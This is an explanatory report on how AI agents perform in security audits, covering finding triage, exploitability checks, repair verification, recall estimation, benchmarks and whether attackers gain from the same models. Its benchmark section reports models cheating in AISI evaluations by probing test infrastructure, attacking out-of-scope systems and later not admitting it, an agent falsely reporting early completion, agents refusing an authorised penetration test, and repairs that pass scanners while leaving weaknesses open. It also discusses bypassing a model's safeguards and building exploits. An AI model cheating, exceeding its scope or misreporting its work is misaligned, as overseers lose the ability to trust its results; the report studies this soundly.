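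The researchers' main example is a security group, a set of firewall rules for resources on AWS. A platform had rated its severity as high because it accepted connections from any address on a port used for administration. An outsider could exploit that only if the group protected something the internet could reach. The agent found that the group protected only internal load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. People already inside the network could still connect, so the agent lowered the severity one level, to medium, instead of dismissing the finding.

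The agent needs more evidence to raise a finding's severity than to lower it. It can lower the severity based on a single observed fact that offsets the attack. To raise it, the agent needs evidence that the weakness is worse than usual, such as a machine with a public address and a critically vulnerable service, and must also check that no firewall or other protection blocks the attack.

Two further rules guard against lowering a finding's severity carelessly. First, the evidence must be relevant to the attack. Disk encryption does not make a public folder safer, for example, because anyone who can read the folder receives the decrypted files. Second, an empty search result does not count as evidence, because the data may never have been collected.

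Wrongly lowering a finding's severity may do more harm than wrongly raising it, because the weakness may then stay open for months, while an unnecessary investigation wastes a few hours. A cautious company could therefore require a second independent fact before moving any finding to the bottom of the list. Making it harder to raise a severity can also be justified. Every finding in the study started at high, so one that the agent leaves alone still gets attention, while a mistaken "critical" may pull engineers away from other work.

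The agent lowered the severity of 58.5% of the findings, raised it for 16.6% and left it unchanged for 24.9%. About 4,100 findings stayed high or became critical, so the number of urgent findings fell by nearly 60%. Most of the changes were modest. Goldberg and Engelberg report separately on 4,772 changed findings where a program could check the deciding fact with the cloud provider. Two thirds of these moved to medium, 20% rose to critical and 14% fell to low or informational.

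In 32% of those 4,772 cases, the deciding fact was that nothing was using the flagged resource. In another 25%, it was that the resource was unreachable from the internet. In 19%, the agent confirmed that the resource was publicly exposed, which usually raised the severity.

Better default severities would not remove the need for this work. Under 62 of 138 rules, the agent raised the severity of some findings and lowered that of others, and for 57 of those rules it did both within a single environment. About half of its verdicts (49%) relied on evidence beyond the flagged resource. That evidence came from connected resources for 30% of all verdicts, as with the load balancers, and from another product's data for 19%.

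The study's design partly explains the balance between lowered and raised findings. The evidence rules favour lowering a rating, and a high finding can fall by three levels but rise by only one. The researchers also did not examine findings the platforms had rated medium or low, some of which may have been rated too low.

### What the 99.4% figure measures

To test the agent's facts, Goldberg and Engelberg queried live AWS accounts directly, without using the map the agent had relied on. For the security group, they checked whether the load balancers were still internal. They confirmed 99.4% of the deciding facts that the checks could settle. The figure falls to 81.8% if every finding they could not check counts as wrong.

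A grade can be wrong even when the fact supporting it is true, so neither figure is the share of grades that were correct. For example, the load balancers may all be internal, but a medium grade may be too low if hundreds of contractors can use the internal network. The agent may also have overlooked something, such as a connection from a supplier's network.

Goldberg and Engelberg did not measure how often the agent missed a fact that would have changed its verdict. If an agent cited a true fact in 99 of 100 cases but missed a decisive one in 20 of those 99, it would score 99% on the live check, although at most 80 of its verdicts would be right.

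The live checks covered one of the two platforms and five types of resource. They did not cover 2,471 changed findings that were decided by facts in other products and policies, and these may be harder to get right. The researchers also had a language model label the kind of reasoning behind each verdict. Two runs agreed 91% of the time, which shows that the labels are repeatable but does not test whether the verdicts were correct.

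The researchers evaluated their own company's system, so an outside test would be valuable. Engineers who know each environment could grade a sample of findings without seeing the agent's verdicts. The general direction of the result is believable because an experienced AISI engineer also judged many of the source review's high and critical reports less serious than the model had suggested, but the exact percentages are less certain.

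### Whether a known flaw affects a given product

When an installed version matches a CVE entry, an auditor also needs to check whether the vulnerability is exploitable in that environment. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this. VEX, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a standard format for stating whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product.

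Researchers from Purdue University and the software company Red Hat collected 75 cases in which a project used a component with a known vulnerability. Each agent received the project's code and the CVE identifier, and had to find everything else itself. Security experts had already decided each case by hand, which took about 30 minutes per case.

The vulnerability affected the project in only 22 of the 75 cases, or 29%. In 38 cases, the project contained the flawed code but never ran it. In the other 15, the project was safe for other reasons, such as a setting that switched off the vulnerable feature. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates, which for the models are averages over three runs.

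| Method | Reports | Real (of 22) | False | Missed | Model cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner | 62 | 17 | 45 | 5 | none |
| Trivy | 50 | 13 | 37 | 9 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 19 | 6 | 3 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 6 | $1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 15 | 5 | 7 | $0.08 |

The two scanners had a precision of 26 to 27%, slightly below the 29% that flagging every case would have given. But the test is hard on scanners because every case came from a code change that mentioned a CVE entry. This excludes the many components with no listed flaw, which a scanner could correctly leave unflagged.

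Tracing whether a project calls the flawed function helped only a little. On the 30 cases from Go projects, it raised OSV-Scanner's precision from 24% to 29%, but the scanner then missed one of the seven real cases. A call in the code may never run, or may run only under conditions that make it harmless.

Opus and GPT-5.5 made almost the same number of errors, but Opus raised more false alarms and GPT-5.5 missed more real cases. A company worried mainly about intruders would probably prefer Opus's errors. With only 22 real cases, however, a difference of three could be due to chance.

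False alarms would make up a larger share of the alerts the models flag if real cases were rarer. If only 5% of a company's alerts were real and the models' error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 76% to about 29% for Opus and from 89% to about 50% for GPT-5.5.

The models were worse at explaining their answers. GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether a project was affected in 89% of cases, but also gave the right reason in only 78%. A company needs the reason to know when to check again, since a flaw in a disabled feature, for example, becomes dangerous when someone enables the feature. Some of these errors are debatable, though. Shi and colleagues reviewed five cases in which GPT-5.5 gave a configuration setting as the reason and the experts said the code never ran. In four of the five, both explanations fitted.

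The experts' answers also involved judgement. Reviewers accepted 88% of the first labels unchanged and settled the rest by discussion. An agent that reads only a project's files can judge only the default or documented set-up, so an auditor still has to check how the tenant runs the project.

### Filtering findings before anyone acts on them

A second model is often the cheapest filter. Suppose it reviews the 59 findings from the first example, keeps 90% of the real ones and lets through 10% of the false ones. About 8 real and 5 false findings remain, which raises precision from 15% to 62%. If a person needs half an hour per finding, human review takes about 6.5 hours instead of 29.5. But the filter also discards about one real weakness, which nobody may look at again.

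This calculation assumes that the two models make independent mistakes. If both share a misunderstanding that accounts for half of the false findings, about 27 false findings get through and precision is 23%. In Shi and colleagues' tests, different models tended to fail on the same categories but made different mistakes within them. Using a second company's model should therefore help, but its errors may still overlap with the first model's.

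The reviewing model is more useful if it looks for new evidence, as the agents in the UK government pilot did when they found a backup mechanism and lowered a finding's severity rating. If the reviewing model receives only the first model's argument, it may accept a mistaken assumption.

A live check compares a finding with the running system. Goldberg and Engelberg cite a study in which active checks cut false positives by 93% on average. In another study they cite, which tested a scanner on over 1,000 storage folders, more than 80% of its default public-access alerts were false.

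The result of a live check can go out of date. In one of Goldberg and Engelberg's cases, the agent lowered a finding from high to medium because the service containing the vulnerable package wasn't running. The danger returns once someone starts the service. The result also depends on where the check runs from, since the office network may reach a machine that outsiders cannot. An auditor should record when and from where the check ran, and repeat it after relevant changes.

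A working proof of concept is the strongest evidence that a weakness is real, provided it succeeds because of that weakness. It is weaker evidence of severity. Downloading a file from the shop's photo folder proves that the folder is open, but the photos were already public on the website.

A team that accepts only findings with a proof of concept will also reject some real ones. The agent may lack the skill to build the demonstration, or there may be no safe way to do it. Some weaknesses, such as missing logs, can't be exploited directly but make an attack harder to notice. A failed demonstration is a reason to examine the finding more closely, and should not be enough on its own to dismiss it.

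These methods suit different stages of triage. A model can review every finding, and live checks can test those that depend on what is running or reachable. Proofs of concept take more work and care, so it makes sense to save them for findings that would be serious if true or that engineers dispute.

### Repairs that leave the weakness in place

The model's repair needs checking too, because it can look right without removing the weakness. In Chauhan's disk example, the model's first attempt switched off the server's public internet address, which looked like a security improvement but left the disk unencrypted.

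Chauhan counted a repair as verified if the file was valid, the original Checkov finding had disappeared and no new type of finding had appeared. All the repaired Terraform files were valid, so checking validity alone would have caught none of the failed repairs. Returning the scanner's output to the model helped most with settings that exposed something to the public, raising the share of verified repairs from 17% to 94%. For insecure default settings, the share rose from 33% to 47%.

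The low success rate of single attempts does not mean that models usually fail to fix a problem they understand. One of Chauhan's prompts asked the model to fix the misconfiguration without saying what it was. The models did even worse when the prompt named the rule and the affected resource, but Chauhan suggests that they may have concentrated on that resource and missed the same mistake elsewhere in the file, and that the more complicated output format this prompt required may also have contributed.

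Checkov can also reject a good repair. In two of the 50 Terraform files, it kept reporting the original problem because other resources in the same file had it too.

The opposite error is more dangerous, because a repair that satisfies Checkov may leave the weakness in place. Alsaid and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens by comparing Terraform's plans, which preview what a file would build, before and after each repair. People then judged whether the repair had achieved its purpose. On real-world files, they called 57 to 71% of the repairs deceptive, depending on the model.

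Each of those percentages rests on only 14 repairs. The main model produced no deceptive fixes in 23 files with deliberately planted faults. It also produced none in another 31 real-world repairs, which the researchers could compare only after adding support that let more plans run. Across all 45 real-world repairs, 22% of the model's fixes were deceptive, compared with 71% of the original 14.

The main example also conflicts with Checkov's published list of rules. Nine of the model's ten deceptive repairs concern a rule that Alsaid and colleagues call CKV2_AWS_11 and describe as a check for overly broad permissions. In Checkov's list, that identifier belongs to a rule that requires traffic logs for private networks. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* lists a similarly numbered rule, also about traffic logs, with low severity.

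Alsaid and colleagues may have recorded the wrong identifier. But if the scanner was actually checking for traffic logs, the model may have added them correctly and still been labeled "deceptive" because of an unrelated permission. The high rates are weak evidence until someone re-examines those nine files. A repair can plausibly pass a scanner's check and leave the danger in place, but this study does not reliably show how often that happens.

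The most direct way to test a repair is to repeat whatever revealed the weakness. For example, a proof of concept that used the online shop's report program to read customer records should fail after the repair. For changes to permissions, Alsaid and colleagues recommend a simulator that compares what each role can do before and after the change. The shop should also check that the monthly sales report still works, because someone may restore the old permission if the repair breaks the report.

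## What the audits miss, and how that can be measured

A team can measure an audit's precision by checking whether each reported finding is real. Recall, the share of real weaknesses that the audit found, is harder to measure because it requires a full list of the weaknesses, which no company has. A report with no findings may mean that the system is safe or that the search was poor.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the online shop has one serious weakness, and an audit returns a clean report. If the audit would catch the weakness 80% of the time, the chance that the weakness is there falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the audit would catch it 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 41%.

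### Where an agent cannot look

A tenant's account usually doesn't show the provider's hardware, its firmware (the software built into a device) or the management network that the provider's staff use to control machines. SemiAnalysis's free audit program tests only what a customer can see, which is why Nanos and colleagues also relied on interviews. But the staff they interviewed may be wrong about their own systems.

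Some network cards in GPU clouds, for example, contain a small computer with its own operating system. Its software stays in place when the provider wipes the server for the next tenant, so a tenant who inspects only the server would not notice that a previous one had tampered with the card. In early tests at a handful of providers, the SemiAnalysis auditors found at least one server from which a tenant could reach the card's computer, which the provider should have prevented.

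Missing data can also hide a weakness. If the shop never switched on access logs for its invoice folder, an agent that searches the logs for downloads by strangers will find none. Goldberg and Engelberg's agent had to disregard this kind of empty result. Files that a tool cannot read have a similar effect. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) tested several code-auditing systems on one program and found 21 vulnerabilities that all of them missed. Four of these were in files that none of the systems could process.

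An agent may also not know what a setting is for. This caused false alarms on AISI's platform, but it can also hide real weaknesses. For example, the shop's report program can read customer records, and nothing in the permission rules shows that it needs only sales totals. A company can help by giving the agent a plain list of who should have access to what.

Agents also run out of time or money. Wu and colleagues at IBM Research used their own system to scan 14 programs and found 2,933 suspected flaws. They had not yet tried to test 808 of these on running software, and they reported them separately from the 1,099 they had rejected after testing or review. An audit report that combined the two groups would wrongly suggest that the 808 untested flaws had been ruled out.

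### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., December 2025; published at ICLR 2026) reports what people and agents each missed on the same live network. Ten professionals and several agents tested a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, each starting with a student's permissions. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

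The researchers built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to temporary specialist agents and a separate stage tries to reproduce each finding. They ran one version on GPT-5 and another on a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
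| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 (82%) | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall on a score the researchers designed, which gives more points for difficult and severe findings. It would have come third if ranked by the number of valid findings. Each version ran only once, so another run might have placed higher or lower. Codex, a ready-made coding agent, stopped in under 20 minutes, reporting that it had finished, and two other agents refused the task.

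Eight of the ten professionals found they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control tool with a graphical web page. ARTEMIS struggled to operate the page. It looked up known problems with the tool, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. In another case it reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

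Working without a graphical interface also helped ARTEMIS. Six professionals found a weakness in a server's management page, but none found the same weakness in an older server, because its encryption was so outdated that their browsers refused to open the page. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and got in. Lin and colleagues still expect agents that can use a graphical interface to avoid many of ARTEMIS's mistakes.

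The researchers then tested whether ARTEMIS lacked the skill to find what it had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version four of the missed weaknesses as targets, with five levels of hints. It found each one at least once, but with the two vaguest levels it succeeded at most once in eight attempts. It often reported something minor on the right machine and stopped looking there. Its main difficulty was therefore recognising what was worth pursuing. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describes a similar pattern in 2025 models, which did well on directed tasks but worse when the target was left open.

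The professionals also missed many vulnerabilities. They made 69 valid reports of 49 different vulnerabilities, so at least 29 of the 49 were found by only one professional. The one ARTEMIS found on an older server brings the known total to at least 50. The most any professional found was 13, or 26% of that total, and the mixed version of ARTEMIS found at most 18%. True recall was probably lower for both, since an eleventh professional would probably have found new vulnerabilities. Most commercial tests last one or two weeks, which would help, but the university's IT staff knew about the study and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

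Newer models have overtaken the ones in ARTEMIS. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 a set of hacking challenges that people had struggled with for up to eight hours, even with help from 2025 chatbots. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in contest data from August, AI-assisted teams were faster, but the best human team solved more challenges.

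ARTEMIS's ranking therefore probably understates what agents can do now. But every hacking challenge has a known solution, so neither of the newer comparisons can show how much a current agent would overlook on a network of 8,000 machines.

### Estimating the unseen from repeated searches

The same agent can find different weaknesses each time it runs. Wu and colleagues scanned an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library, ten times with the same small model and the same 8,115 pieces of code to judge. The runs reported similar numbers of suspected flaws, between 125 and 147 each, but only 56 flaws appeared in all ten runs, out of 243 different ones reported in total.

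Confirmed vulnerabilities vary less between runs than other findings do. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), an average run recovered 68 to 91% of the confirmed vulnerabilities found across two runs, depending on the model. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) repeated its scans five times. Of the known flaws that models found at least once, 85% appeared in every run, compared with 14% of the reports that matched no known flaw. The known flaws came from Snyk's own scanner, so they may be unusually easy to recognise. A company that discards any finding seen only once may therefore miss some real vulnerabilities that are harder to find.

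Repeated runs of a small model can be good value. On average, three of the ten Pillow runs recovered 76% of the suspected flaws that the ten runs found in total, and five recovered 86%. Five runs cost about $805, while a single run with GPT-5.5 cost about $900 and reported roughly as many suspected flaws as one run of the small model. However, nobody confirmed these flaws, and Wu and colleagues had already divided the work into narrow questions that suit a small model.

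Auditors can also use the overlap between searches to estimate how many weaknesses every search missed. Suppose one search of the shop's cloud finds 30 weaknesses, a second finds 24, and 12 appear in both. The second search found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the weaknesses, there are 24 / 0.4 = 60 in total. The two searches found 42 between them, so about 18 remain.

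This works only if the searches are independent. In practice, both searches tend to find the obvious weaknesses and miss the obscure ones, so the overlap is too large and the estimate of the total is too low. Wu and colleagues applied a related method to their ten Pillow runs and estimated that the runs had found about 80% of what their system could report.

They also compared the runs with 21 real vulnerabilities disclosed and fixed after that version of Pillow came out. The ten runs together reported four of them, or 19%. Sixteen of the 21 never reached the model, often because the system had no rule for that type of flaw, so more runs would not have found them.

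Using different models makes the searches more independent, but only up to a point. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight agents on code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. The four best, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each found about three in four vulnerabilities. Three of them together found about nine in ten, but adding the four weakest agents to the four best found only one more vulnerability. All eight missed the same 23, far more than would be expected if their errors were independent. A team therefore gains a lot from adding a second or third strong model, but very little from adding a fifth.

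### Testing against old versions and planted flaws

To measure recall directly, a team needs a system whose vulnerabilities it already knows. One option is an old version of a program, since people have had time to find its vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues used an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, and 64 vulnerabilities disclosed after that version's release.

| System | Model | Found (of 64) | Recall | Total reports |
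|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's BugStone-E2E | GPT-5-mini | 33 | 52% | 103 |
| OpenAI's Codex security scanner | GPT-5.5 | 22 | 34% | 52 |
| Anthropic's open-source scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 23% | 26 or fewer |
| Visa's scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 5% | 26 or fewer |

The winning system, built by IBM's researchers, also made the most reports. The test covers one program, so the ranking could differ on other programs. The size of the answer key also affected the scores. In an earlier version of the test with only nine vulnerabilities, the Anthropic and Visa systems both scored zero.

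This kind of answer key contains only flaws that someone later found and published. Recall is probably lower for flaws still undiscovered. A model trained after the fixes appeared might also have memorized them, which would raise its score.

A cloud team can run the same test on its own history. It could restore a staging copy to last year's configuration, have the agent audit it, and count how many the agent finds of the mistakes the team has fixed since then. If there are too few old mistakes, someone who is not running the audit can add, say, 20 new misconfigurations to the staging copy and keep a list of them.

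If the agent finds 16 of the 20, its measured recall is 80%. But with so few flaws, luck could account for much of that. The Wilson interval, which Goldberg and Engelberg also used for their error margins, gives a range of plausible values. For a measured recall p on n planted flaws, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true recall in about 95% of such tests.

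| Planted | Found | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

If the same audit also found 40 real weaknesses, a recall of 80% would mean that there were 50 in total and the agent missed 10. It would have missed about 3 if its recall were 92%, and about 29 if it were 58%. Even if the agent found all 20 planted flaws, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 84%.

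The result applies only to flaws like the planted ones. Suppose the 20 planted flaws are 15 simple mistakes, such as public folders, and 5 attack paths that combine several permissions. An agent that finds all 15 simple mistakes and 1 of the 5 paths scores 80% overall but only 20% on the paths, which may be the more dangerous group. The team should report the detection rate for each type separately and plant enough flaws of each type to estimate it reliably.

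Planted flaws can also favour the tool if both come from the same sources, as with TAC, the AWS permissions detector. A company can reduce this problem by basing them on its own past incidents or by asking an outside tester to choose them.

Planted flaws may also be too easy to spot, because they are newer than everything around them or have names such as "test". The team should plant them only in a staging copy, where no intruder can use them, and remove them before anyone copies the staging settings into production.

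### Why benchmark scores mislead

Benchmarks also score agents against a list of known flaws, which can be incomplete. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents sometimes reported valid vulnerabilities that were missing from the benchmark's list, including some zero-days. An automatic grader may count such a discovery as a false alarm. Recall also leaves out any unlisted flaws that the agents missed.

A benchmark may also give agents information that they would have to find themselves in a real audit. Most agents in AgentCyberRange improved substantially once they received the addresses of the vulnerable pages, but a score earned with those addresses is a poor measure of how well an agent searches. Single scores also hide trade-offs. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) found that some penetration-testing agents had better recall while others raised fewer false alarms, and none reported all the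 known vulnerabilities in a single run.

Earlier runs can contaminate later ones. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had already made in the target system, which reduced the time and cost of its run. Anyone comparing models should restore the system to its original state before each run.

Models also cheat in tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope as a shortcut to the goal. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of text. Some models instead searched the internet for the solution, attacked systems outside the task, or probed the testing software for the answer.

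All five models that AISI tested tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That would be about 67 of the 475 runs per model reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. AISI used another model to look for cheating and treats the rates as minimums because that model may have missed some cases.

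A setup error had made one test impossible to solve. During that test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

A published score can be right even if the model tried to cheat. AISI's staff read the records of its published evaluations, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating affected the results, though they cannot rule out a shortcut that nobody noticed. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another organisation that tests AI models.

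A test with planted flaws can have the same problem. If the agent can read the list of flaws, or the record of the changes that introduced them, it can score 100% without auditing anything. The team should keep both out of the agent's reach, and someone should check the logs to see how the agent found each flaw.

The agent's own account is a poor substitute for those logs. When AISI asked models about their conduct afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. A company should be cautious when an agent says it has checked everything, and should compare the logs with the company's own list of systems. If the agent examined only 60 of the shop's 80 cloud resources, the audit report should list the other 20 as unexamined.

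## Whether the same ability serves attackers

An agent that finds a route to the online shop's customer records for the owner could find the same route for an intruder. Whether this makes the shop less safe depends on three claims: that auditors and attackers need the same skills, that an attacker could work under the conditions of the published audits, and that attackers gain more from the models than defenders do. There is good evidence that the skills are the same. Whether an attacker could work under the audit conditions varies from case to case, and informed people still disagree about who gains more.

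### Finding a weakness and using it

An attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit for it, as Epoch AI points out in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. An auditor can often stop sooner, because a programmer can usually fix a flaw once someone has shown that it crashes the program.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model receives the flawed program and the patch, and earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its own choice. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the points but never reached the last stage, which the strongest models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. It could have helped a programmer check whether a bug was real, but would have been much less useful to an intruder.

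*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped to users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks got past the browser's defences, most of which Anthropic's earlier Firefox tests had left out, and read a file from the visitor's computer. Building each attack took up to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing.

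The $1,000 excludes most of what Epoch AI spent on its Firefox research, which came to more than $100,000 including early tests and building a realistic test environment. It spent about as much on Chrome without success. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

The difficulty of building an attack protects cloud customers less than it protects browser users, because many misconfigurations need no exploit. If the shop's invoice folder is public, anyone who finds it can read the invoices. For this kind of weakness, auditors and attackers need almost the same skill.

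Attackers and auditors each need some abilities that the other doesn't. An intruder has to stay unnoticed and adapt when defenders react. An auditor has to judge how serious a finding is and fix it without disrupting routine work, such as the monthly sales report. But their tools overlap heavily. In a case that Amazon reported in November, the attackers ran their agents on Cairn, an open-source framework built for authorised penetration testing.

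### Where the audits started

The published audits began from quite different positions, and an attacker could reach some of them more easily than others.

| Test | Starting position | Who could start there |
|---|---|---|
| UK government pilot | Published source code | Anyone |
| SemiAnalysis audit | An ordinary customer's account | Anyone the provider accepts as a customer |
| ARTEMIS test | A student's access to the university network | A student, or someone with a student's login |
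| AISI's two probes | A researcher's access to the platform | A dishonest employee, or someone with a researcher's login |
| AISI's source review | The platform's private repository | Staff, or anyone who obtains a copy |

The government pilot is the easiest to imitate. Anyone could have run a model on the same repositories, and many criminal groups could afford the £13,000 in tokens spent on the nine organisations. An outsider would have had more trouble deciding which of the 407 findings mattered without the departments' knowledge of where other protections were in place. They could have tested the findings on the live services, but would have risked setting off an alarm.

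The SemiAnalysis audit should worry tenants more, since paying customers could see information about other customers, and a spy can be a paying customer. However, renting a GPU cluster costs money and leaves a billing record. Nanos and colleagues also had help that a spy would lack, including interviews with the providers about how they had built their systems.

AISI's five-step path is harder for an outsider to reproduce, because they would also need to obtain a researcher's login, which the £150 in tokens doesn't cover. Weak credentials have been a common way into cloud systems, so getting a login may not be hard.

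### One open route against many repairs

Defenders have the source code, permission to search and the power to fix what they find. They can also repeat a failed step without worrying about setting off alarms. But they have to sort through every finding, true or false, while an attacker can ignore the false leads as long as one lead works.

Attackers can also choose their victims. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into any one company, an attacker who tries 100 similar companies has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one. Each company still faces only a 1% risk, so an attacker can succeed while most defenders see only failed attempts.

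A calculation shows how better models could help either side. Suppose the shop has 20 possible ways in, each with probability m of staying open after an audit. If one is open, an attacker finds and uses it with probability q. If the 20 are independent, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − (1 − mq)²⁰.

| Chance that a weakness stays open (m) | Chance that an attacker uses an open one (q) | Chance of a break-in |
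|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 26% |
| 5% | 60% | 46% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 26% |
| 1% | 60% | 11% |

Doubling the attacker's success rate nearly doubles the risk if the shop changes nothing. If the shop also halves the share of weaknesses it leaves open, the risk returns to its original level, and any further reduction in that share makes the shop safer than it was. So a more capable model can raise or lower the risk, depending on how quickly the shop uses it and repairs the weaknesses.

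The assumption that agents miss weaknesses independently is probably too pessimistic for an organization that audits itself. Different agents tend to overlook the same things, so if the organization and the attacker use similar models, the organization will tend to find and fix the weaknesses that the attacker's agent would otherwise find.

Inside the network the advantage shifts towards the defenders, since a single alarm can end a long attack if somebody acts on it.

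### How far open-weight models trail

Companies that offer closed models run them on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and cut off a user. The developer of an open-weight model lacks that control, because anyone can run a copy in private. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as it takes an open-weight model to match the best closed ones.

In July 2026, AISI estimated this delay at 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks. It had previously estimated 6 to 10 months, based on internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. For the new estimate, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, then looked for older closed models with similar results.

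The main comparison used 70 short tasks. A technical person with little security experience could do eighteen of them, while eight required an expert with ten or more years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

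AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the strongest at cyber tasks.

The open-weight models were much cheaper than Opus. At advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task versus $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents versus $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could buy about 70 full-length DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but extra runs help little if they all stop at the same difficult step.

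These costs are approximate because AISI used other companies to host the open-weight models. It also made no special effort to get the best out of those models, so it probably underestimated their ability slightly. The network results are weaker evidence than the short-task results, since they come from only a few ranges and do not show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

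The estimate was also made before any open-weight model had matched the large jump that closed models made in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that the estimate does not predict how soon one would. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, four months behind. But its ExploitBench results show how large the April jump was, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

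A lead of a few months can make a large difference. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measures length by how long a human expert would take. At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and a model seven months ahead about 2.8 times as long. These ratios are rough, because AISI calls the trend an imperfect description of past results.

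### GLM-5.3 and later estimates

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay achieved little if Anthropic's tests are right. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests.

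Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that its own restrictions matter. However, a Firefox experiment by Epoch AI, which does not sell a rival model, supports their claim.

GLM-5.3 may still be weaker than Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it where closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier, on an index that combines many cyber benchmarks. If Barry counts back from the August release, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even so, the two models could have the same ability, with one using it less reliably.

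Nothing in Barry's estimate suggests that the gap has narrowed since July, but the two estimates come from different tests, so we can't conclude that it has widened either.

The gap between open and closed models seems largest on long attacks. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That standard is generous, since a model that rarely succeeds will meet it with enough attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the closed models' lead more to keeping a long operation coherent and recovering from setbacks than to basic knowledge.

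Even so, open-weight models are making similar progress. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, another test of long operations. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did so within months.

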